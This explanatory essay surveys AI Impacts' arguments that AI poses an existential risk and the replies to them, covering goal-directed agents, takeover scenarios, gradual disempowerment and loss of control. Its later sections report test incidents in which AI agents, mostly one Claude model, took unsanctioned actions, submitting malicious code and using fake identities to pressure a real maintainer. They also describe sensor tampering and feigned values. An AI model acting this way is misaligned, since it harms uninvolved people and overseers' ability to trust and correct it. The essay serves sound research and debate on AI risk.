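# Katja Grace's AI Impacts pages on the arguments that AI is an existential risk

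## What the AI Impacts pages are and how they sort the arguments

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop and affect the world. The researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. By AI Impacts' own account, it grew out of a project that used structured arguments to compare charitable causes. Its founders turned to AI when they saw how little research existed on the risk, and they replaced the "fragile" argument format with a looser web of linked pages. In one part of that web, now a public wiki, Grace, with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, has returned to structured arguments and set out in numbered premises the reasons people give for thinking AI is an existential risk.

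AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* opens by defining an existential risk (x-risk) from AI as a risk that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or "drastically limit human influence over the long-run future". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, instead follow the philosopher Toby Ord, who speaks of "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A future run well by AI systems would count as a catastrophe under the AI Impacts definition but arguably not under Ord's. Grace and her co-authors seem aware of this difference, because their arguments about lost control add the premise that a future without human control would probably be bad.

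AI Impacts has drawn criticism for its funding, some of which has come from Open Philanthropy, a funder that promotes effective altruism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers saw an alarmist bias in the group's survey of their field. That complaint was about the survey, not the argument pages, which include objections to every entry.

### How the pages grew

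AI Impacts published the oldest page, *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts*, on 28 September 2021. Despite its title, the page argued only that advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence. The step from large impacts to large risks did not come until 2024.

Grace (2022) listed the holes she saw in the best-known argument for AI risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She described the post as a step "on the way to making pages on AI Impacts" about such arguments and the replies to them, and had not yet reviewed what others had written on the subject.

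Most of the pages took their present shape in the summer of 2024. A draft of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, last edited on 18 June, had eleven entries and deliberately left out evidence from opinion. Grace last edited two companion pages, an overview and a page of scenarios, on 15 July. The final list, published in August, had ten entries because it combined three of the draft's entries into one and added expert opinion.

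The three merged entries concerned weapons that small groups could use and nobody could defend against, lone actors who would no longer need many helpers, and accidents with powerful technology. All three remain as "versions" of a single argument in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, alongside a fourth about faster discovery. The merger shortens the list, but it groups terrorists with careless laboratories, which call for different precautions. It also leaves the bluntest objection to the lone-actor entry, that it "says nothing about its strength", only on the longer page.

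Between June and August, "competent malign agents" became "competent non-aligned agents". The new wording doesn't imply ill will, only goals that conflict with human welfare. The argument's conclusion also changed, from "some chance" of a future opposed to human welfare to AIs primarily controlling the future, a stronger claim that someone who accepted the June version could easily reject.

The argument pages have hardly changed since then. AI Impacts' *Recent Changes*, the wiki's edit log, shows no edit to any of them after 26 September 2024 in the copy AI Impacts generated on 11 May 2026. That last edit only rephrased an assumption on the competent-agents page, and the log's one edit from 2025 or 2026 clarifies how the group counted survey responses. So any objection in the list that a technology "may not be feasible soon" is a judgement from 2024. The wiki's index, AI Impacts' *Existential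 risk from AI*, still links to the older overview and not to the list of ten.

### What an entry contains

Most entries open with a picture and an analogy. A losing game of Tetris, for instance, stands for people who can no longer keep up with events. The numbered premises follow, usually three or four, along with one to three "selected counterarguments" and, in most cases, a link to a longer page. The pages give no probabilities for the premises and no replies to the counterarguments, so readers can easily see where they disagree but can't tell how likely the authors think any conclusion is.

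Seven of the ten entries also name people who "probably endorse" the argument, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Young is 80% confident in each attribution. According to the notes, for four of the arguments this is his probability that the person would have endorsed the argument at the time of the quotation, and for the other three it is his probability that the person would agree that the quotation applies. With 19 attributions at 80% confidence, readers should expect about four to be wrong.

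In the quotation supporting the catastrophic tools argument, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that "some experts" worry about AI and biological weapons, and adds that there was no strong evidence that the systems of the day posed this risk. This falls well short of endorsing an argument that AI is an existential risk. The blog copy of the list, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, uses a more cautious heading, "People who have favorably discussed this argument", and notes that a person may find another argument stronger or more complete.

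### Four scenarios and some general evidence

An argument is a line of reasoning, and a scenario is a way that events could go. Several arguments can support one scenario, so AI Impacts also has a page, *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, that starts from four catastrophic scenarios.

In the most discussed scenario, malign AI agents control the future. People build AI systems that have goals and outperform humans at many valuable tasks, including strategy. The systems want a future that humans would not want, and they gain control either by slowly accumulating social and economic power or by carrying out a plan to destroy humanity. AI Impacts calls the main argument for this scenario the most suggestive of all, "though not watertight".

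In another scenario, AI empowers bad human actors. Terrorist groups today can recruit only from the tiny share of talented people who agree with them. If money could buy cognitive labour for any purpose, this would limit them less. AI Impacts adds the possibility that almost anyone who suddenly gained enormous power would do regrettable things with it. It judges that these considerations raise the chance of catastrophe, "but not massively".

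The remaining two scenarios don't require a malicious actor. AI labour may be misdirected, so that someone uses a new weapon or hazardous technology by mistake and causes destruction that no one wanted. Or competition may become destructive, because behaviour that survives well spreads even if all parties dislike the result, and AI intensifies the competition.

AI Impacts also lists "general evidence", which supports the existence of a risk without pointing to a specific scenario. The two items listed are the opinions of machine learning researchers and the rule of thumb that very large changes are dangerous.

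The page also gives a general counterargument that applies to every scenario. It holds that human extinction is a rare event, and extinction by uncontrolled AI strikes many people as absurd, so it should start with a very low probability. The reasoning in favour of the risk is not rigorous, and nobody has tested this style of reasoning against outcomes, so it should not move anyone to a high probability. The starting probability matters because arguments strong enough to multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten would raise a probability of 0.1% to about 1%, but a probability of 5% to about 34%. AI Impacts accepts in its overview page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, that the likelihood of an AI takeover depends strongly on this prior.

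The counterargument is strong against confident predictions of doom but much weaker against concern, since even a 1% chance of extinction would justify a large effort to prevent it. The low prior is also open to challenge, because humanity's record of survival comes almost entirely from periods when people had no technology that could have wiped them out. That record also concerns only extinction, while the pages also cover a drastic loss of human influence, which may well warrant a higher starting probability.

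### Direct and indirect routes

One reader of the AI Impacts blog post complained that a taxonomy is valid only if people can use it, and expected at least a brief mention of how remedies differ between the types of risk. The scenarios suggest that the remedies depend on whether the route to catastrophe is direct or indirect. On a direct route, AI systems themselves take or receive control of the future, so the remedy has to involve their goals, their powers, or the decision to build them. On an indirect route, AI raises a danger that comes through people, other technologies or competition, and older remedies such as arms control and biosecurity can help.

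| Argument | Route | Scenario it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Direct | Malign agents control the future |
| Second species | Direct | Malign agents control the future |
| Loss of control via inferiority | Direct | Malign agents control the future |
| Loss of control via speed | Direct, but debatable | Malign agents control the future |
| Human non-alignment | Indirect | AI empowers bad human actors |
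| Catastrophic tools | Indirect | Bad human actors; misdirected AI labour |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Indirect | Destructive competition |
| Powerful black boxes | None named | None |
| Large impacts | None named | General evidence |
| Expert opinion | None named | General evidence |

This sorting is an interpretation of the scenario page, informed by the overview. The labels "direct" and "indirect" are not AI Impacts' own, but they are used elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, has a chapter called "Direct and Indirect AI Risk". Grace and Young come closest to this distinction in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, a report on an informal poll from September 2024, where they contrast arguments about "normal human processes getting out of hand" with arguments about "bad new agents".

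Their contrast matches the table except on the speed argument, which the AI Impacts overview lists under malign agents and the poll report groups with the human processes. Both placements are defensible. The argument is that events may come to move too fast for human choice to matter. This could happen without any AI system having goals, but if humans are no longer choosing, AI systems will probably be making many of the choices. The black-box argument is also hard to place, because it doesn't specify what "undesired consequences" would follow from systems that nobody understands.

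An indirect route can also lead to a direct one. For example, competition between companies or states might push developers to release agents they cannot control.

This is close to what Ord calls an existential risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk in itself, but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity but could push the countries involved to build or use weapons that would. An AI arms race is also a risk factor, and it can contribute to either route because it raises the chance of armed conflict and discourages safety precautions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can already act as a risk factor without reaching human-level general intelligence. Most of the ten arguments,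 by contrast, concern future systems much more capable than those of 2024.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an irreversible decline, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative type, many smaller disruptions, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability, weaken society's resilience over a long period until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh associates decisive risk with a takeover by superintelligent AI, but this distinction is separate from the table's distinction between direct and indirect risks. For example, an engineered plague would be abrupt but indirect, while a takeover by AI agents that gained power over decades would be gradual but direct. The scenario page allows for both slow and fast takeovers.

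Of the ten arguments, multi-agent dynamics is the closest to an accumulative risk, but its premises concern competition, not a general erosion of institutions. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is therefore missing from the list. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, makes a similar criticism of a different classification of AI risks, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, and draws on Kasirzadeh to call for a wider set of mechanisms.

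### Why ten arguments are not ten risks

AI Impacts warns at the top of the list that the arguments often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some use different concepts to describe the same path to the same catastrophe.

The total risk depends on how many of the ten arguments describe separate risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each argument identified a separate and independent 3% risk of catastrophe. The chance of escaping all ten would be 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of catastrophe. If the arguments described only the four scenarios, each with an independent risk of 3%, the total would be about 11%. If all ten described the same 3% risk, the total would be 3%.

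Readers can make the same mistake if they treat the arguments as evidence and revise their opinion after each one. A LessWrong commenter, responding to a copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, declined to ask readers how much each argument should multiply their odds because the multipliers are not independent. For example, the second-species argument and the competent-agents argument both depend on the assumption that greater ability brings greater power. If one of them has already persuaded a reader of this, the other should change the reader's opinion less. A reader who comes to doubt the assumption should give both arguments less weight.

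Overlap is useful because if one argument for a scenario fails, another that rests on different premises can still support it. Expert opinion adds less independent support than it seems to, because many of the experts presumably formed their views by thinking about the other nine arguments. Counting their verdict in full on top of those arguments would count some of the same reasoning twice.

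## The argument from competent agents and Grace's 2022 counterarguments

One of the most common arguments for existential risk from AI is that people will build AI systems with goals, that those goals will conflict with human welfare, and that the systems will be capable enough to achieve them. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, Grace and her co-authors set it out as two assumptions, three premises and a conclusion. Most of the objections come from her 2022 essay.

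### The argument step by step

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that humanity will at some point develop superhuman AI, meaning systems at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and much better at some. The second is that nobody makes any further special effort to prevent an existential catastrophe. This second assumption is meant to show what would happen without such effort, so that people can decide how much to make. It doesn't imply that such effort is unlikely.

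Premise I is that at least some superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Humans meet this loose standard despite their inconsistent preferences. Companies have a reason to build such systems because some valuable work requires pursuing a goal. Training may also produce them unintentionally. Finally, "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with some goals will come to pursue them more consistently. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each swap and end up with what it started with, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

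Premise II is that the outcomes these systems prefer will probably be about as bad as human extinction. Nobody can fully describe what humans want, and most other goals give a system reasons to seek knowledge and power, which brings it into conflict with people. Harmful goals are easy to find and can be profitable for a while. An AI whose only goal is to increase a company's revenue might serve the company until it had enough power to disregard everyone else. Developers also have no reliable way to give a system any specific goal. Even if they had one, they would choose different goals from one another, and the safest systems might not be the ones that spread.

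Premise III is that if most superhuman AI systems have bad goals, they will very probably take control of the future from humans and make it bad. This could happen quickly, if a system with far better technology or strategy destroyed humanity because people stood in its way. It could also happen gradually, as AI systems used their greater intelligence to accumulate power and resources. Either route would be enough for the premise to hold.

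The premises don't quite fit together, because premise I is about *some* systems and premise III is about *most* of them. In 2022 Grace wrote premise I as a claim about "any given" superhuman system. The newer wording is easier to defend, but it allows for a few dangerous agents among many harmless systems, some of which could help to contain them. The quick route might still work under the newer wording, since one system could be enough, but the gradual route seems to need something closer to a majority.

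In the argument, each premise has a "substantial" probability and the conclusion has a "non-negligible" one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that premise I has a probability of 0.6, that premise II has a probability of 0.5 if premise I is true, and that premise III has a probability of 0.4 if both are true. The probability of all three is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%. A reader who gave each premise 0.8 would get 51%, and one who gave each 0.3 would get less than 3%, so moderate disagreements about the premises can produce a very large one about the conclusion. These figures also take the two assumptions for granted. If people do make special efforts to prevent a catastrophe, the risk could be much lower.

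### Useful agents may fall short of maximizers

Much of Grace's essay depends on the difference between having a goal and being a utility maximizer, an agent that always does what it expects to score best on one fixed ranking of outcomes. Premise II is most convincing for maximizers. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with red cubes, but they would compete if both projects needed the same limited energy. A maximizer has a reason to want control of anything that could help it, which may be everything.

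No physical system can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculations are intractable. Grace uses "pseudo-agents" for machines that push toward a goal without being maximizers, and she imagines them on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end. A system near the other end might keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. A "weak pseudo-agent" makes an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about or changing itself to pursue it more consistently. Her example is a robot that runs on a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without any internal pressure to become more coherent. The wiki page uses a horse as the example instead. A horse is useful and somewhat goal-directed, and it is probably worth more than a horse that zealously optimized for something.

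Customers want goal-directed systems because they then don't have to work out every step. But if systems that maximize a goal do damage whenever the goal is slightly wrong, customers also have a reason to choose much less goal-directed ones. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She also doubts that pressure toward coherence always makes a system coherent. For example, an entity might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they stay circular if it tries to fix them by valuing oranges and pears equally.

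The AI safety researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply most directly, in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, by dropping utility maximization from the argument. They call a system goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, and they argue that the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. A system can drive a car across town without being dangerous. But if humanity has failed to achieve something, a system that can achieve it must find a plan that nobody has found, and most such plans include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition makes objectives harder. Winning an election, for example, is more difficult when the other side also has a powerful AI.

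Jenner and Treutlein accept that people will mostly avoid building systems they know will cause a disaster. They still expect trial and error to fail, either because the world gets worse in ways nobody notices or because safety methods that worked on weaker systems suddenly stop working on stronger ones.

This reply shows that the argument doesn't need perfect maximizers, but it is less convincing as a claim about hard tasks in general. Proving an unsolved theorem, for example, would mean finding a new route to a difficult goal, but the search can stay within mathematics. The reply is strongest for tasks that involve other people, such as business, politics and war, where manipulation is often a shortcut.

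### How much error in an AI's values is safe

Grace argues that an AI's values could differ somewhat from human values without being fatal, though Premise II can sound as if any difference would be. Humans differ from one another, and one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI anywhere within it would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to other people. A wider range includes agents with worse values who behave acceptably because it is in their interest. The risk depends on how far from human values training leaves an AI, and how much distance is safe.

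Grace expects the distance to be small. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. If someone left boredom out of a description of human values, the best future according to that description might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. Children make that mistake when they draw from memory, and a person who wrote down human values from memory might well forget boredom. A system that learns from many examples makes much smaller mistakes. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own, because its real values could be almost anything.

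Jenner and Treutlein agree that some small errors are harmless. Suppose the value an AI assigns to each outcome, *U′*, never differs from the true value, *U*, by more than a small amount ε. The AI can overrate its favourite outcome by at most ε and underrate the truly best one by at most ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best.

Jenner and Treutlein worry about a different kind of error, where *U′* is almost perfect in familiar situations but badly wrong in a few others. Their main example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check its work. Everything looks fine, so people who judge by the sensors would reward the AI. An AI that searches hard for the highest score will tend to find the cases where the score is wrong. They think the comparison with faces fails for this reason too. An image generator produces typical faces, but if someone searches for the image that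 a face-detecting program rates highest, the result isn't a face. Superhuman performance requires something more like that search, because there are no superhuman examples to copy.

That answer seems right for a system that searches hard for the top score. But Grace doubts that useful systems will do this, and a weak pseudo-agent that behaves like a typical person would resemble the image generator more than it would resemble such a system. Her two objections therefore support each other, and evidence that AI systems look for extreme solutions would weaken both.

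### Takeovers are expensive, and corporations haven't managed one

Even an AI with bad goals needs a reason to seize power. Grace gives the example of her own wish for some good romance in her life. Controlling the universe would presumably help, but gaining that control would be so hard that the idea is absurd. She suspects most goals are like this, and asks how much easier a takeover would have to be for an AI before it became the best plan.

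Whether an AI should attempt a takeover depends on how much it can get without one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI can get 90% of what it wants by ordinary means, all of it after a successful takeover, and none after a failed attempt. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If ordinary means would give it 1% of what it wants, any chance above 1% is enough. Goals that are easy to satisfy are therefore much safer than goals with no natural limit.

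Jenner and Treutlein don't answer this point separately. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, which would also make a takeover easier. They think short-term goals wouldn't help much, because an AI that could take over within a year might do so to achieve a goal only a few years away. But people will also learn from experience and may use some AI systems to guard against others, so the ability needed for a takeover will rise too, and neither essay shows whether it will rise faster than the systems' abilities.

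Grace's broadest objection is that the argument proves too much, which she shows by replacing AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from human welfare, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they are far more capable than any individual. By the same reasoning, corporations should take control of the future, yet few people consider them an existential threat. Perhaps they are harmless because they consist of humans who can restrain them, or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. If so, Grace writes, the argument about AI needs to include that difference.

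Jenner and Treutlein name one difference between corporations and AI systems. A corporation employs only a small part of humanity, and its employees only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate, so it has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. AI systems may not have these limits. This is a good answer, but it makes premise III harder to establish, because AI must then surpass large human organizations, not just the most capable person.

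Grace also argues that people with AI tools may keep up with AI agents, that employers may not trust those agents, that some tasks leave little room for improvement, that AI may at first do only a small share of the world's thinking, and that concepts such as "control" are vague. Her doubts about how powerful individual intelligence is and how fast AI will progress matter more for the arguments about losing control.

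Grace concluded that enough of these uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein think a catastrophe is probable eventually if AI development continues without big advances in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They disagree with Grace partly because their conclusion assumes no such advances.

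### Grace's pictures and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Grace follows each objection with a sketch of what the world might look like if she is right, and some of these sketches can now be checked.

In one of Grace's sketches, people mostly want systems like the early GPT models or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Demand has moved the other way. The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI (2026), reports that people increasingly use models to carry out long tasks without supervision. This supports premise I in its loose sense, but it doesn't show that the models are close to being maximizers, since a weak pseudo-agent could also do long tasks. Another sketch, in which AI systems trade stocks and make films but "rarely do anything shocking", already allows for a world full of agents.

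It is harder to say whether AI systems become more coherent as they improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They looked for sets of three outcomes where a model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. A single ranking also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked their own top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

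These results are some evidence for the coherence that Grace doubted. They are mixed on premise II, because larger models were more averse to coercive power but also more opposed to future changes in their values. The main weakness is that the models only answered questions, and coherent stated preferences don't show that a system will act on them over a long task.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into two parts:

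error = bias² + variance

Bias is a consistent tendency toward the same wrong result, and variance is the scatter between attempts. The "incoherence" of a model's errors is the share that comes from variance. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a toy experiment that trained models to imitate an optimizer, larger models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

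The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This favours Grace, and it is compatible with the other study, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still behave erratically over a long task. But incoherence is measured as a share of a model's errors, so it can rise even while the model makes fewer errors. The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues warn that consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve when the training objective is wrong, which is largely the kind of case Premise II is about.

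An incident in July 2026 gives more direct evidence of what agents do on hard tasks. AISI was testing whether AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but it did so to complete its task.

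This incident is hard to reconcile with Grace's picture of agents that rarely do anything shocking. It is close to what Jenner and Treutlein predicted, because a difficult objective led to a strange strategy that involved manipulating people. But humans had set the objective, so the incident is evidence of extreme means and not of goals hostile to humanity.

AISI researchers later replayed the attack with a simulated internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They restarted the model just before it submitted the code and added to its notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. With more of this information, the model more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers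 also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently attacked in situations where they had said attacking would cause harm. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't, perhaps partly because it more often recognized that it might be in an alignment test.

These replays weaken the comparison with faces. In Grace's hopeful sketch, AI systems care about what people care about, "as far as we can tell". Anyone who had only questioned Mythos 5 might have thought its values were close enough, but its actions on a long task were much worse than its answers. The replays also show a consistent failure, unlike the erratic failures in *The Hot Mess of AI*. However, the replays began after the model had settled on the attack, and it took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 original runs.

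The conditions were unusual. AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its intended scope. Some agents went beyond that scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI couldn't establish when the model recognized that it was acting in the real world, or how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

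Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic blames "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. But the search was very broad, and the model probably had no way to reach the internet in many of those transcripts, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave when they have the chance.

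None of these incidents tests premise III. One suspicious maintainer stopped the worst attack in AISI's tests, but AISI warns that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

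## Arguments that humans lose control

AI systems with bad goals would still need a way to take power from people, which the competent-agents argument covers only briefly. Four other arguments on the AI Impacts wiki focus on how people could lose control. In one, AI is like a more intelligent species; in another, people hand over decisions to AI because it makes better ones; in a third, events move too fast for anyone to steer; and in the fourth, competition leaves everyone worse off. Most of these arguments work even if no AI system wants power.

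### A more intelligent species

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* claims that humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because of humans' superior cognitive abilities. If a "species" with greater abilities appeared, humans would therefore lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value. According to the argument, AI will be that species. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk, but "very far from airtight".

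The argument's weakest step is its explanation of human dominance, which rests on a single case. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but they haven't dominated moths in any clear sense. Grace makes the same point about gnats. These examples show that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. But they are a poor test of what happens in a conflict, because elephants and moths want few of the same things, whereas AI systems and people might well compete for land, energy and political influence.

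Grace's evidence about humans is more relevant, because people do compete with one another. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and the high-IQ society Mensa isn't a major force in the world. She uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too similar for such comparisons to show much. About 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst human players, and perhaps 400 to 2,800 points separate an amateur from a player who moves at random, so humans differ a lot even on a scale that starts at random play.

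Her main objection is that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and coordination. She imagines a Stone Age genius, Alice, and an ordinary modern American, Bob. Alice might spend a whole day fetching water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob benefits from the discoveries of millions of people, and from banks and the internet, which help him cooperate with strangers. An AI with human-level intelligence and nothing else would probably have about as little power as Alice.

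The same reasoning applies to a system somewhat more intelligent than any human. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI twice as clever as anyone else wouldn't have technology twice as good. It could only buy a larger share of the technology that everyone uses, and only if people paid it. If its owners kept the money, it might gain very little power.

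But Grace also guesses that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at absorbing humanity's knowledge, and that they coordinate better. If she is right, her objection applies to a single brilliant machine but not to a large population of AI systems that share what they learn. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, note that many AI agents working together have already produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

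"Cognitive abilities" is also a vague term, since calculators outperform every human at arithmetic but don't dominate humans. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom AI Impacts quotes, avoids this problem by predicting that AI will surpass humans at the tasks humans use to maintain control of the world. His version doesn't depend on why humans came to dominate other animals. But it requires AI systems to outperform whole governments and companies, and those systems would probably need people to give them access to money and positions of authority.

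### Decisions pass to whoever makes them best

People might willingly give AI control over decisions, according to AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. It assumes that AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions, so people will give them most decisions where competence matters. It also assumes that the systems will be able to take others by manipulating situations. If AI systems make most decisions, the argument goes, humans will lose control of the future, and that future will be bad by human standards.

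The researcher Ajeya Cotra compares humanity's position to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. He has to hire someone to run it, but interviews and trial periods can't show him which applicants care about his interests and which only know how to seem trustworthy.

Cotra's analogy allows for dishonest applicants, but the argument works without them. Suppose that AI sets prices better than any human manager. A shop that leaves pricing to its manager will lose customers to one that uses AI, so both shops hand over their pricing, and later their hiring and investment. Each decision is sensible, and no AI system has to want power or deceive anyone. The danger then depends on the last premise, that a future outside human control will be bad.

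AI Impacts gives one counterargument, which is that people don't usually lose power by owning software far superior to them, even if it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. A driver who lets a navigation app choose every turn still chooses the destination. This is a good reason not to measure control by counting decisions. It is less reassuring about the future, because it depends on users being able to tell whether the software did what they wanted. A driver notices when the car arrives in the wrong town, but someone whose company relies on AI for management, investment and the design of new machines might not notice a problem for years, and might by then have no employees who could take over.

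In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a similar idea, which they call gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how it would happen in three areas. In the economy, AI would replace workers and then decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated content would change what people value. In politics, AI would run an effective state in which citizens no longer participate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed citizens' labour, and that cultures had to keep people alive and productive to last. AI could remove both constraints.

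*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, accepts much of this but argues that the convincing versions either require misaligned AI or leave some people in power. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are still human, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and would have strong reasons to cooperate to prevent it. The critique estimates that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

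Kulveit replied that people can keep formal ownership after losing real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed. On that reading, the example looks more like a violent takeover.

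The critique seems right that gradual disempowerment is much less likely if AI systems reliably do what particular people want. But its main alternative, a world where a few people hold all the power, is also worrying because most people would still lose control. That outcome may not meet AI Impacts' definition of an existential catastrophe, since some humans would still control the future.

The critique also questions whether handing over control would be bad. It suggests that if AI systems are aligned and more competent than people, keeping humans in charge would be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The heir in Cotra's analogy is also a child, but he is in danger because he can't tell which adults to trust. Whether people should hand over control therefore depends on whether they can check an AI's alignment first and take control back if they were wrong.

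Jedlička instead objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their account, each loss of human influence leads to further losses, and nothing counteracts this. Historically, people have reacted to new technologies by organizing, regulating and fighting over them, so Jedlička expects AI's progress to branch, reverse or change suddenly. This makes a smooth decline in human influence less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Workers can strike because employers need them, and they would lose that power if AI replaced them. Jedlička also warns that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

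### Events too fast to steer

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* claims that AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. People need time to notice problems and choose a response, so faster change gives them less control. Similarly, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres during a driver's 1.5-second reaction time, so even a driver with perfect brakes can crash. Events could become so fast that human choices hardly matter, and a future not shaped by ongoing human choices will probably be bad.

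The argument has four versions, depending on what speeds up:

- AI systems act much faster than the people they replace, which is a form of the inferiority argument.
- New AI systems arrive faster than technologies of similar impact did in the past.
- AI speeds up the invention of other technologies, such as weapons. This overlaps with an indirect route, because the harm would come through the weapons.
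- Society changes faster in response to new technology.

The step from less control to almost none is the weakest. AI Impacts points out that AI will also help people detect and respond to dangers faster. But people won't think any faster, so they may have to let AI respond for them, which leads back to the inferiority argument. AI Impacts also doubts that deliberate steering has played a large role in civilization's survival so far, or that AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies. The same reasoning would support worry about many technologies, so it may not help identify the dangerous ones.

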